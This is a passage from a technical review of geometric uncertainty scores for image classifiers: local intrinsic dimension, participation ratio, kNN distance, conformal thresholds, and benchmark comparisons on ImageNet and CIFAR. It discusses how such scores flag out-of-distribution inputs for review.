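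The theoretical definition doesn't apply to the displaced input. No data lie within 2 units of it, so F(r) = 0 for small r and r F′(r)/F(r) is undefined. The estimator still returns a number because it uses only the ratios of the distances.

A high LID can therefore mean that a point lies off the data, not that the data there have many dimensions. This makes LID useful for flagging unusual inputs, but it also makes the name misleading. Ma and colleagues, who proposed LID for detecting adversarial inputs (inputs that someone has altered slightly to mislead a model), attribute the high estimates to the dimension of the region around the altered input and to neighbours from several surfaces. In the example, however, displacing a point from a single flat sheet is enough to produce a high estimate.

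Estimating the neighbours' own LID is one way to tell the two explanations apart. If their values are near 3 and the input's is 26, the input is probably off their sheet. If their values are also near 26, the data in that region probably do vary in many directions.

### How many neighbours?

Under the power law, (r_j/r_k)^m is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so m ln(r_k/r_j) is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The estimator depends on a sum of k − 1 such terms, whose relative standard deviation is 1/√(k − 1). For their k − 2 version, Levina and Bickel find a variance of m²/(k − 3), and Amsaleg and colleagues find a standard error of m/√k for large k. In each case the relative standard error is about 1/√k, which is 22% at k = 20, 10% at k = 100 and 4.5% at k = 500.

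These are large errors for a score on a single input. The formula in Amsaleg and colleagues gives an estimate of 10 a 95% confidence interval of 7.0 to 17.8 at k = 20, and 8.4 to 12.4 at k = 100. If every familiar input had a true local dimension of 10 and every unfamiliar one had 12, sampling noise alone would limit the AUROC to about 0.71 at k = 20 and 0.90 at k = 100.

Many papers report the average LID of a dataset, and averaging cancels most of this noise. Yu and colleagues, for example, average over all the images they give to a vision model, and find that models with a lower average LID tend to generalise better. This result compares models, so it doesn't show whether a model is more likely to be wrong about an individual image with a high LID.

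As with the kNN distance, a larger k reduces the noise but widens the neighbourhood, and in high dimensions even a few dozen neighbours can extend beyond the local region. If 50,000 reference points are spread evenly through an m-dimensional ball with the input at the centre, the radius that contains the nearest 50 is a fraction (50/50,000)^(1/m) of the ball's radius. This is 3% in two dimensions, 50% in ten and 93% in a hundred. For most inputs, which are not at the centre, a neighbourhood that large extends past the edge of the data on one side. The count of neighbours then grows more slowly with radius than the power law predicts, and the estimated dimension is too low.

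In Levina and Bickel's simulations with a five-dimensional normal distribution, the average estimate was much too high for the smallest values of k, close to 5 by about k = 10, and too low for large k. The underestimation shrank with more data and grew with the dimension. Yu and colleagues also find that the estimated dimension of vision-model embeddings falls steadily as the neighbourhood grows.

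Some of this dependence on k reflects a real change in the data's dimension with scale. A line with a little noise around it looks one-dimensional from a distance but fills the surrounding space up close. In another of Levina and Bickel's simulations, 100 highly correlated points looked like a line, while 2,000 points from the same distribution filled the space around it. The estimate therefore depends on the size of the reference set as well as on k. Ma and colleagues show that LID can work on random batches of 100 points with k = 20, but each neighbourhood is then a fifth of the batch, so the estimate describes the data at a coarse scale.

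Benchmarks that average estimates over a dataset are not a direct guide to choosing k for single inputs. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which the Levina–Bickel estimator did best with k = 10, the smallest of the four values tried. Averaging over a dataset removes most of the noise but leaves the bias, which favours a small k. The estimate for a single input keeps all its noise, and its bias matters less if the bias is similar for every input. A k of 100 or more is therefore a more sensible starting point for flagging inputs, if the groups in the training data are large enough.

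*Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation within Tight Localities* estimates dimension from the distances between all pairs of points in a neighbourhood. According to the paper, the usual estimators need hundreds of points, while this method gives stable estimates from as few as 20. Twenty points have 190 pairs, but many pairs share a point, so their distances carry less information than 190 independent distances would.

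### Recent estimators

Newer methods mostly try to correct the low bias in high dimensions and the sensitivity to noise.

For each point, Ong and colleagues divide the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest, take the logarithm twice, and average the results over the dataset. The average is approximately a linear function of ln m, where m is the dimension. They fit the line once on simulated normal data of the same sample size and prove that, as the sample grows, the result does not depend on the distribution of the data. On 24 synthetic surfaces of known dimension with 2,500 points each, their estimator had a mean error of 10.0%, compared with 16.0% for the Levina–Bickel estimator. With 5,000 points, the errors were 9.3% and 11.7%.

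The second logarithm limits the influence of extreme ratios. If the first two neighbours are at nearly the same distance, the Levina–Bickel formula with k = 2 gives an enormous value for that point, which can dominate the average. The method still needs the average, because an estimate from a single input's two neighbours is typically off by a factor of 3.6 in either direction. The published version is therefore of little use for flagging individual inputs.

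Noise remains a problem for all the distance-based methods. Ong and colleagues placed a six-dimensional sphere in an 11-dimensional space and added random noise to the coordinates. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised their own estimate from 6.1 to 8.5 and the Levina–Bickel estimate from 5.9 to 8.0. The TwoNN estimate, which uses only the ratio of the distances to the two nearest neighbours, rose from 5.9 to 10.2.

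*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) reduces this sensitivity by comparing more distant neighbours, such as the 10th with the 5th, because noise changes the smallest distances most. It builds on the older DANCo method, which uses the angles between neighbours as well as their distances. Estimates from distances tend to be too low and those from angles too high, so combining them cancels part of the error. Using more distant neighbours lowered the mean error from 27.7% to 17.6% when the noise was 40% of the typical spacing between neighbours.

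In a second experiment, on simulated data with a dimension of 70 and vectors scaled by different amounts, DANCo's original objective gave an estimate of 22.8. After the researchers divided out the known scales, it gave 71.9. This is another reason to scale embeddings to unit length before comparing them, although lengths in a real network may vary for reasons that the simulation leaves out.

*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) estimates dimension without neighbours. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns how the log-density varies across the data space by learning to remove noise from data. Near a sheet of data, the log-density drops steeply in the directions that leave the sheet and is nearly flat along it. The method estimates the dimension by computing the curvature in every direction and counting the flat ones.

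Osada's method had a mean error of about 5 dimensions on synthetic data with 900 dimensions in a space of 1,024. Two neighbour-based methods had errors of 825 and 891. An overestimate could be off by at most 124, so these methods must have given estimates of roughly 75 and 9. Osada's method needs a diffusion model trained on the same data, which for embeddings would usually mean training a new one. Its derivation also assumes that the point lies near the sheet, which may not be true of an unfamiliar input.

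When flagging inputs, noise in the dimension estimate is more harmful than a consistent proportional error, because noise changes how the inputs are ranked. An estimate that is 30% too low for every input ranks them just as well as a correct one. With a large enough k, the 2004 formula is still hard to improve on without adding complexity.

We also shouldn't treat the estimates as the true dimension of the data. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Schulte and Rügamer that, under a mild smoothness condition, the layers of a network cannot increase the true dimension. Yet nearest-neighbour estimates rise through the early layers of image networks before they fall again. The layers can cause this rise by stretching the data, which changes the distance ratios.

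### Participation ratio and spectral entropy

These two measures describe the shape of the neighbourhood. The program takes the k neighbours, subtracts their mean, and computes their covariance matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the neighbours' variances along perpendicular axes, from largest to smallest. If all neighbours lay on a line, one eigenvalue would be positive and the rest would be zero.

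The program can avoid building the full 768 × 768 matrix by computing the singular values of the centred table of neighbours, which has only k rows, and squaring them. The squares are proportional to the eigenvalues, and the constant cancels in both measures. *Information-Theoretic Quality Metric of Low-Dimensional Embeddings* (2025) computes the entropy of each neighbourhood this way.

The participation ratio is

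PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

For eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 8 and the sum of squares is 22, so the participation ratio (PR) is 8²/22 ≈ 2.9. If D eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, the ratio is exactly D. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. Adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but raises the matrix's rank by one.

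For the spectral entropy, first divide each eigenvalue by their sum to get shares p_i. In the example these are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

which is 1.21 here. Its exponential, e^H = 3.4, is the effective rank. Like the participation ratio, it equals 1 for points on a line and D for an even spread in D dimensions. Taking the exponential preserves the order, so spectral entropy and effective rank always rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC.

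The effective rank is never smaller than the participation ratio. In terms of the shares, the participation ratio is 1/Σ p_i², where Σ p_i² is the arithmetic mean of the shares, each weighted by itself. The effective rank is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the same shares with the same weights. A geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, so its inverse is never smaller. In the example, the arithmetic mean is 0.344 and the geometric mean is 0.297. The two measures are equal only if all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

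The gap between the participation ratio and the effective rank can be large when many weak directions share part of the variance. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the diversity of language model outputs, points out that entropy is more sensitive to these weak directions. If one direction has half the variance and 100 others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is about 4 and the effective rank is 20. A neighbourhood with five equal directions scores 5 on both measures, so the two measures disagree about which neighbourhood has the higher dimension.

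The participation ratio discards the weak directions in the tail. This makes it the safer choice if those directions are noise, but a worse one if they are real but rare kinds of variation.

The names often cause confusion. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* uses "effective rank" for the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, which gives 2 in the example instead of 3.4. Bailey and colleagues study the entropy of the distances from a point to its neighbours, which is not the spectral entropy. For neighbourhoods of the same radius with more than one dimension, the entropy of the distances falls as LID rises, because the distances become more alike.

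### The small-sample ceiling

Fifty points, once we subtract their mean, can spread out in at most 49 directions, so neither the participation ratio nor the effective rank of 50 neighbours can exceed 49, however many dimensions the data have. The estimates fall short well before they reach this limit. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio of a sample:

1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/n + 1/q + 1/PR(true)

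Here n is the number of points and q is the number of coordinates that researchers recorded from a larger population, such as the neurons in a brain area. For a network's embedding we observe every coordinate, so the middle term drops out. Subtracting the mean reduces the effective number of points by one, so n = k − 1.

If 50 neighbours come from a cloud that spreads evenly in 768 dimensions, the rule gives 1/(1/49 + 1/768), or about 46. This value depends mostly on k, the number of neighbours. The table shows the expected participation ratio for several evenly spread clouds and neighbourhood sizes.

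| True dimension | k = 50 | k = 200 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 91 |
| 768 | 46 | 158 | 434 |

With 50 neighbours, increasing the true dimension from 100 to 768 raises the participation ratio only from 33 to 46. The higher-dimensional neighbourhood still scores higher, so the score could still separate inputs, but noise can more easily hide the much smaller difference. Values from different k are not comparable, because the same cloud of points can give 46 for k = 50 and 158 for k = 200.

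Local principal component analysis, which counts the large eigenvalues of a neighbourhood's covariance matrix, has a similar ceiling. It was the method with the error of 891 in Osada's comparison, and it had the same error for 900-dimensional data in 3,072 coordinates. An estimate of 9 in both cases would be expected if the neighbourhoods contained about ten points, because ten points span at most nine dimensions.

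Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms in the calculation that multiply a point by itself. These terms don't reflect how different points relate, and in a small sample they make up a large share of the total. Their corrected estimator averages only over distinct points. In simulations with a true dimension of 50, its estimates were close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

They also tested the correction on Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 numbers per layer, using the embeddings of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low, though it still showed roughly how the dimension changed from layer to layer. The corrected ratio changed little with sample size.

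The correction cannot add information that a small neighbourhood lacks. With 50 neighbours, the approximate rule converts a participation ratio of 45 to about 550 dimensions, 46 to about 750, and 47 to about 1,150, so small irregularities in the data would move the corrected value by hundreds. The correction is small and safe when the true dimension is far below k, but the corrected value is unreliable when the true dimension is far above k.

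Chun and colleagues also have a local version, which applies the corrected estimator to the points within a given radius. In their simulation it recovered the true dimension despite noise, while TwoNN's estimate was much too high. But their noise correction needs two measurements of every input, each with independent noise, and a network that always gives the same embedding for the same input provides only one.

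### Where the measures disagree

None of the three measures depends on scale. Doubling every distance multiplies the eigenvalues by four but leaves the participation ratio, the entropy and LID unchanged. An input in a sparse region can therefore have normal values for all three, and only the kNN distance shows that its neighbours are far away.

LID can provide information that a distance alone does not. Ma and colleagues construct two points that each have 50 neighbours within the same radius. The points have the same mean distance to their neighbours and the same estimated density, but their LID estimates are 1.53 and 4.36.

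LID differs most from the other two for inputs that lie off the data. Suppose many neighbours fill a disc of radius 1 evenly and the input is at its centre. LID, participation ratio and effective rank are all 2. If the input moves 2 units perpendicular to the disc, LID rises to about 19. The participation ratio and effective rank remain 2, because the neighbours and their mean do not change. A monitor that used only the eigenvalues would therefore not detect the move.

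If the program measures the spread around the input instead of around the neighbours' mean, the displacement becomes the dominant direction and the participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.3, whereas displacement raises LID. Software that skips centring has a similar problem, since the neighbours' shared direction from the origin can dominate the eigenvalues.

LID and the participation ratio also conflict for an input between two tight groups. Suppose its five neighbours are at distances 4.9, 4.95, 5.0, 5.05 and 5.1, with two in one group and three in the other. LID, dividing by k, is about 50 because the distances are almost equal. The participation ratio is close to 1 because the neighbours differ mainly along the line that joins the groups. If the groups belong to different classes, the input may well be ambiguous, but someone who expects trouble only at high dimension would find the low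 participation ratio reassuring.

Elongated data cause a milder disagreement. Levina and Bickel simulated five correlated variables and found that LID stayed near 5 until the correlation was very close to 1, because small neighbourhoods still filled all five dimensions. At a correlation of 0.5, the whole cloud has a participation ratio of 2.5 and an effective rank of 3.4. Both measures would be higher for a small neighbourhood inside the cloud, because it would be rounder. In high-dimensional embeddings, even 50 neighbours can span most of the data, so the shape of the whole cloud is likely to affect the neighbourhood's eigenvalues.

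Curvature, by contrast, raises both measures. Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, although a circle is a one-dimensional curve. The LID estimate for one of these points, using all the others as neighbours, is 1.4. Both measures approach 1 as the neighbourhood shrinks to a short arc.

*Measure Before You Look* used synthetic and biological datasets to compare LID and participation ratio as checks on methods that compress data into fewer dimensions. It found that LID was informative in regions of mixed density, while the participation ratio reflected the overall pattern of variance. One can therefore change without the other even when both are calculated correctly.

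## Setting a threshold and combining the signals

An operator who sees a kNN distance of 1.15 or an LID of 26 still has to decide whether to use the prediction. What counts as high depends on the encoder, the reference set and k, so the operator compares the score with the scores of ordinary inputs:

1. Set aside ID inputs that are neither in the reference set nor in the encoder's training data. These form the calibration set.
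2. Score each of them against the reference set, exactly as if it were a new input.
3. Sort the scores and place the threshold so that the desired share, say 95%, falls below it.

A threshold set from the training data comes out too low, because each training point in the reference set is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. If the three nearest other points are at distances 0.21, 0.25 and 0.40, the kNN distance for k = 3 should be 0.40, but the program returns 0.25. With k = 1, every training point scores zero, and a threshold of zero flags every new input. The self-match matters much less at k = 50, where it shortens the distance by about 0.2% in ten dimensions.

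Even when self-matches are skipped, the embeddings of training points may cluster more tightly than those of new inputs from the same distribution, because the encoder was trained on those points. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) kept the 1,000 reference images for a CIFAR-10 classifier separate from the training images, the calibration images and the images used to fit a combined score.

### Conformal p-values

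A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a number between 0 and 1. With n calibration scores,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the input's) / (n + 1)

If 19 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as a new input's score, that input's p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that an operator who flags every input with p ≤ 0.05 will flag an in-distribution input with a probability of at most 5%.

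The proof ranks the new input together with the 999 calibration inputs. If all 1,000 are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. Its p-value is 0.05 or less only if it ranks among the 50 highest, which has a probability of 50 in 1,000. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) defines inputs as exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive video frames generally are not. Inputs that arrive after a distribution shift are generally not exchangeable with the calibration inputs either, so the threshold may stop working after a shift.

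The guarantee holds for any scoring rule fixed before calibration, even one that assigns random numbers. It limits false alarms but sets no minimum on how many OOD inputs the detector catches. A p-value of 0.02 doesn't mean that the input has a 2% chance of being ID or that the prediction has a 2% chance of being right.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an operator has only one such set, and an unlucky one can produce too many false alarms for as long as it is in use. The actual rate varies between calibration sets according to a known Beta distribution. For a 5% target, it is between 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of sets with 999 scores, and between 1.7% and 10% for 95% of sets with 99. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) tested this distribution in *Out-of-Distribution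 Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* at a 10% target, using 53 calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each, and the observed rates matched it closely.

When data are scarce, cross-conformal methods divide them into folds and score each fold with a detector fitted on the others. This takes little compute for a kNN distance, since fitting only means storing embeddings. But the encoder has still been trained on the held-out fold, and removing that advantage would mean retraining the encoder for each fold.

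### One threshold or one per class

Some classes occupy a larger region of embedding space than others, so a single threshold that passes 95% of all ID inputs might flag 9% of the dogs and 1% of the trucks. To make these rates more even, the operator can compare each new input only with calibration inputs that received the same predicted class, since the new input's true class is unknown. The counting argument then applies within each group.

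Setting a separate threshold for each class leaves much less calibration data per threshold. Dividing 50,000 images among 1,000 classes leaves about 50 per class. With so few images, the false-alarm rate for a class could be anywhere from 0.5% to 10.6%, so the rates may vary as much between classes as they did with a single threshold. Pooling similar classes is a reasonable compromise.

Equal false-alarm rates across classes are not always desirable either. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how much each ImageNet class varies outside the main directions of variation in the embeddings. Classes with more of this variation tended to have more errors, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.64 across networks. A single threshold will tend to flag more inputs from these classes. Per-class thresholds remove that tendency, which suits an operator who wants false alarms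 spread evenly but may not suit one who wants to catch errors.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, and its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Suppose also that it wrongly accepts 38.5% of OOD inputs, the average FPR95 that Sun and colleagues found for the kNN distance on ImageNet with contrastive training. The detector then flags 615 of the 1,000 OOD inputs and 4,950 of the 99,000 ID inputs, so only about 11% of its flags are correct.

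| OOD inputs among 100,000 | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 4,995 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 615 | 4,950 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 6,150 | 4,500 | 58% |

A better detector would not help much at this threshold. Even if it caught all 1,000 OOD inputs, only 17% of its flags would be correct, because accepting 95% of ID inputs produces 4,950 false alarms. If the detector caught 615 OOD inputs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.6% for half its flags to be correct. FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD inputs the detector catches at such a strict threshold, so the operator has to measure that separately.

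The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the share of flags that are false alarms. In a batch of m inputs, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of false alarms below α, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on space-shuttle sensor data, using a different anomaly score and α = 0.2. Their detector caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were false alarms.

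The procedure needs a large calibration set when OOD inputs are rare. With 999 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. In a batch of 100,000 inputs, 1,000 of them OOD, with α = 0.2, the procedure can flag inputs with that p-value only if there are at least 500 of them. About 99 ID inputs will have it by chance, so about 400 OOD inputs must score higher than every calibration input. If only 300 do, the procedure flags nothing. With 49,999 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.00002, and ten inputs with that p-value are enough.

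### Combining the signals

Confidence, the classifier's highest class probability, lies between 0 and 1, whereas an LID estimate may be 20. The usual first step is to standardise each signal by subtracting its mean on held-out data and dividing by its standard deviation. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the prediction is wrong from the standardised signals z_j:

P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + Σ b_j z_j)))

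The weights b_j come from labelled inputs marked right or wrong. These must be separate from the calibration inputs that later set the threshold.

A signal adds something beyond confidence if the model performs better on new inputs when fitted with both than when fitted with confidence alone. Repeating the comparison on random resamples of those inputs shows whether the difference exceeds the noise.

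In Gogulapati's experiment, adding an embedding distance to confidence and softmax entropy made predictions of the CIFAR-10 classifier's errors worse. The AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.881, and resampling gave an estimated drop of 0.035 to 0.049. The harm was greatest among the classifier predictions that looked safest. The 5,000 least suspicious images included 8 errors when ranked by entropy alone and 34 when ranked by the three-signal score. Among the 9,000 least suspicious, the counts were almost equal, at 281 and 286.

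Gogulapati suggests, without testing it, that standardisation is a partial cause. Confidence had a mean of 0.981 and a standard deviation of 0.074. On that scale, confidences of 0.9999 and 0.99 are only 0.13 standard deviations apart, although the second leaves a hundred times as much probability for the other classes. Ordinary variation in distance can therefore reverse their order. The experiment shows that an extra signal can make a fitted score worse, but it isn't evidence against kNN distance in particular, because it used one network and the distance to the centre of the predicted class.

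Percentiles avoid this problem because they depend only on rank. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) recommends combining p-values for a similar reason: rescaling scores to a common range leaves their distributions with different shapes.

### Why the signals overlap

All these signals, including confidence, are computed from the same embedding, so an embedding between classes tends to have both low confidence and a large kNN distance. The kNN distance and LID also use the same sorted list of distances, and both rise when a point moves away from the data.

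Shin and Kim measured how much information the distance and confidence share. They computed distances using the part of each embedding that remained after removing its main directions of variation. Searching for neighbours only among images of the predicted class, instead of all images, improved the distance's AUROC for detecting errors by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone, and by about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence.

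Their final method uses this remaining part of the embedding and the 100th-nearest neighbour in the predicted class. It converts confidence and distance to percentiles s_c and s_d among correctly classified validation images, with low values for suspect inputs, and adds their logarithms:

S = w ln s_c + (1 − w) ln s_d

The weight w, tuned on ordinary validation images, was between 0.70 and 0.95. The combination raised average AUROC over shifted versions of ImageNet from 0.854 to 0.855 for one network and from 0.832 to 0.841 for another whose confidence was less reliable. These improvements are small, but the combination matched or beat confidence in 382 of 385 comparisons on a measure based on the risk-coverage curve.

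The result can also depend on the task. *SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) used a decision tree with at most three levels to predict failures of models that map disasters from satellite images. Adding embedding distances to the models' own uncertainty raised AUROC from 0.80 to 0.84 for burn scars and left it at 0.74 for floods. For landslides it rose from 0.63 to 0.66, but the test set had only 68 images. None of these experiments included LID or a spectral measure, so anyone who adds one has to test whether it helps.

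When signals overlap, their fitted weights are also a poor guide to how useful each signal is. In Gogulapati's model, confidence had a positive weight, as if higher confidence made errors more likely. Confidence and entropy ranked the test images almost identically, so the model could give one of them the wrong sign and compensate with the other.

### Combinations that fit only one kind of unusual input

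Developers sometimes fit the combination on OOD inputs instead of errors. Each OOD collection differs from the training data in its own way, and the combination may become specific to those differences. Fitting it on plant photographs, for example, might make it flag any input whose embedding lies near the flower classes, which would not help detect pictures of textures.

*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measured this by testing each combination on new images from a collection it had seen and on images from an unseen one. The table shows AUROC for distinguishing OOD from ID inputs.

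| Score | ImageNet, seen | ImageNet, unseen | CIFAR-100, seen | CIFAR-100, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula, no fitting | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Four fitted signals | 0.895 | 0.883 | 0.822 | 0.796 |
| Linear fit on the whole embedding | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On unseen collections, the four-signal combination did worse than the formula that needed no fitting. The drop in performance was much larger when the inputs to the fit revealed which class an embedding was near, as the whole embedding does. Having many parameters was not the main cause. Distance, LID and spectral measures do not reveal the class, so the drop from fitting a combination of them should be closer to that of the four signals. Tuning a single constant on one designated collection caused no measurable drop. Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a network to be uncertain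 on example outliers, which improved detection of most collections with new classes but not of handwritten digits.

Anyone who fits on OOD examples should therefore leave out an entire collection for testing. Fitting on ID errors avoids this problem, but many ID errors come from ambiguous inputs with close neighbours. The fit may therefore give distance little weight and miss the unfamiliar inputs that distance was meant to detect.

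A simple alternative is to keep the tests separate and flag an input if either its confidence or its distance is extreme. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, together they flag at most 5% of in-distribution inputs, however correlated the tests are. For two detectors, this is the same as the majority vote in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024), which counts a tie as out-of-distribution.

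### What to do with a flagged input

The system can withhold its answer, pass the flagged input to a person or a slower model, or save it for labelling. If a person reviews every flag in the base-rate example at one minute each, the 5,565 flags take about 93 hours. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, and the review reliably corrects it, reviewing an input is worthwhile when its chance of error is above 2%. Applying this rule requires a probability of error, which neither a distance nor a conformal p-value provides.

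An operator with labelled data can instead choose a threshold based on the error rate they will tolerate among accepted predictions. For each candidate threshold, Gogulapati computed an upper confidence bound on that rate and kept the thresholds whose bound was at most 5%. With 1,000 labelled images, thresholding entropy accepted 85% of the test images, with wrong predictions on 2.05% of those, while thresholding the three-signal score accepted 81%. With 250 labelled images, thresholding entropy still accepted 71%, but no threshold for the three-signal score met the requirement.

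Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues recommend showing reviewers which signals caused each flag and recalibrating periodically with new labels. The new labels should include some randomly chosen unflagged inputs, since labels for flagged inputs alone give no estimate of the errors the detector missed.

Adding flagged inputs to the reference set without retraining the model is risky, because later inputs like them will have close neighbours and pass even if the model still gets them wrong. Shin and Kim store only training examples that the classifier got right, and the same rule would keep out new examples that it gets wrong.

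### Storage and search

Comparing an input with Sun and colleagues' full ImageNet reference set takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, unless the program uses an index that skips most of the set. LID adds almost no computation because it reuses the distances from that search. The spectral measures also need the neighbours' vectors, but they add only about 5 million multiplications for 50 neighbours.

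Shin and Kim reduce computation and memory use by searching only the predicted class and storing only the remaining part of each embedding. Their reference set for ImageNet takes about 0.6 gigabytes, and scoring one image adds about 50 microseconds on a consumer graphics card. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues replace the stored embeddings with 64 cluster centres, partly because developers do not always publish the embeddings of their training data. These centres are enough to measure an input's distance to the nearest centre, but not to estimate the local dimension around it.

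Updating the encoder changes every embedding, so the operator must re-encode the reference inputs with the new encoder and recompute the calibration scores and thresholds. At the speed Sun and colleagues measured, encoding all of ImageNet one image at a time would take about two and a half hours.

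## Testing the scores on out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

Much of the evidence for kNN distance so far comes from papers that introduced the method or a rival to it, and each paper picked its own test images and settings. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that compared about 40 methods using the same test images and settings for each. Yiyou Sun, the lead author of the 2022 kNN paper, is also an author of the benchmark, so it is not fully independent, but some of its results are unfavourable to kNN distance.

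### Near and far inputs

The benchmark divides OOD collections into near and far. Its first edition, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD images as those showing new classes in a style similar to the training data, and far-OOD images as those showing new classes that also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, the near collections contain small photographs of other objects, and the far ones contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

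ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say what resembles them, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD collections into near and far groups by how well detectors did on each. The gap in detector performance between the two groups is therefore partly a product of the sorting and shouldn't count as a finding. The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein selected by hand. The far group contains images of plants, textures and a selection of general photographs.

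The benchmark tunes settings such as k on separate validation images, whose OOD classes do not appear in the test set. The table gives AUROCs for detecting OOD images using networks trained with cross-entropy loss. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training data | Near, kNN | Near, confidence | Far, kNN | Far, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.880 | 0.930 | 0.907 |
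| ImageNet-200 | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.932 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet | 0.711 | 0.760 | 0.902 | 0.852 |

On CIFAR-10, the kNN distance had the highest near-OOD AUROC of the 20 scores that work with an already trained network. On ImageNet, it ranked 15th of 19 on near-OOD images and seventh on far-OOD ones. The CIFAR-10 lead is much larger than the variation in AUROC between three training runs, which was only about 0.002. The ImageNet figures come from a single network.

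Distance does worse than confidence on near-OOD images, possibly because they resemble known classes. For example, the embedding of a new dog breed probably lies among those of known dogs, so its kNN distance is small, but the classifier may split the probability between two breeds, which lowers its confidence. Distance may do better on the far-OOD group because that group includes textures, where kNN distance did best in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiment.

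No other score did best in every test either. ASH, which trims the network's activations before scoring, did best on ImageNet, with AUROCs of 0.782 for near-OOD inputs and 0.957 for far-OOD inputs, but its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.753. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that counts blurred or restyled images of known classes as in-distribution, and they report that it was a significant challenge for every approach.

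### Large pretrained encoders

The networks in the table above are small by current standards. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025, revised 2026) tested 21 vision transformers with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. Most of them had first been trained on a much larger collection. The next table shows FPR95 in per cent, averaged over the five collections that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet, with a separate column for NINCO. The largest class score is the classifier's highest output before conversion to probabilities. The Mahalanobis distance here uses embeddings scaled to unit length.

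| Encoder and fine-tuning data | kNN | Largest class score | Mahalanobis, scaled | kNN on NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT v2, ImageNet | 42.6 | 50.7 | 37.6 | 56.6 |
| BEiT v2, ImageNet-21K | 35.1 | 25.8 | 29.8 | 44.3 |
| EVA-02, ImageNet | 40.6 | 55.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 |
| EVA-02, ImageNet-21K | 55.0 | 34.3 | 50.6 | 56.5 |
| DINOv2, none | 40.2 | 32.8 | 34.5 | 54.7 |
| CLIP (large), ImageNet-12K then ImageNet | 30.1 | 43.6 | 27.1 | 33.7 |
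| Average of 21 encoders | 42.3 | 49.6 | 37.6 | 49.3 |

The ranking of the scores depends heavily on the encoder. The kNN distance had a lower FPR95 than the largest class score on 14 of the 21 encoders and a higher one on the other seven. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet lowered the kNN distance's FPR95 by 7.5 points for BEiT v2 but raised it by 14.4 points for EVA-02.

The comparison with the scaled Mahalanobis distance was much more consistent. This score beat the kNN distance for all 21 encoders on the five-collection average and for 20 on NINCO. Several encoders are versions of the same model, so the 21 results are not independent, but the margin averaged almost 5 points. The scaled Mahalanobis distance is a good first choice for an operator with one of these transformers and labelled training data.

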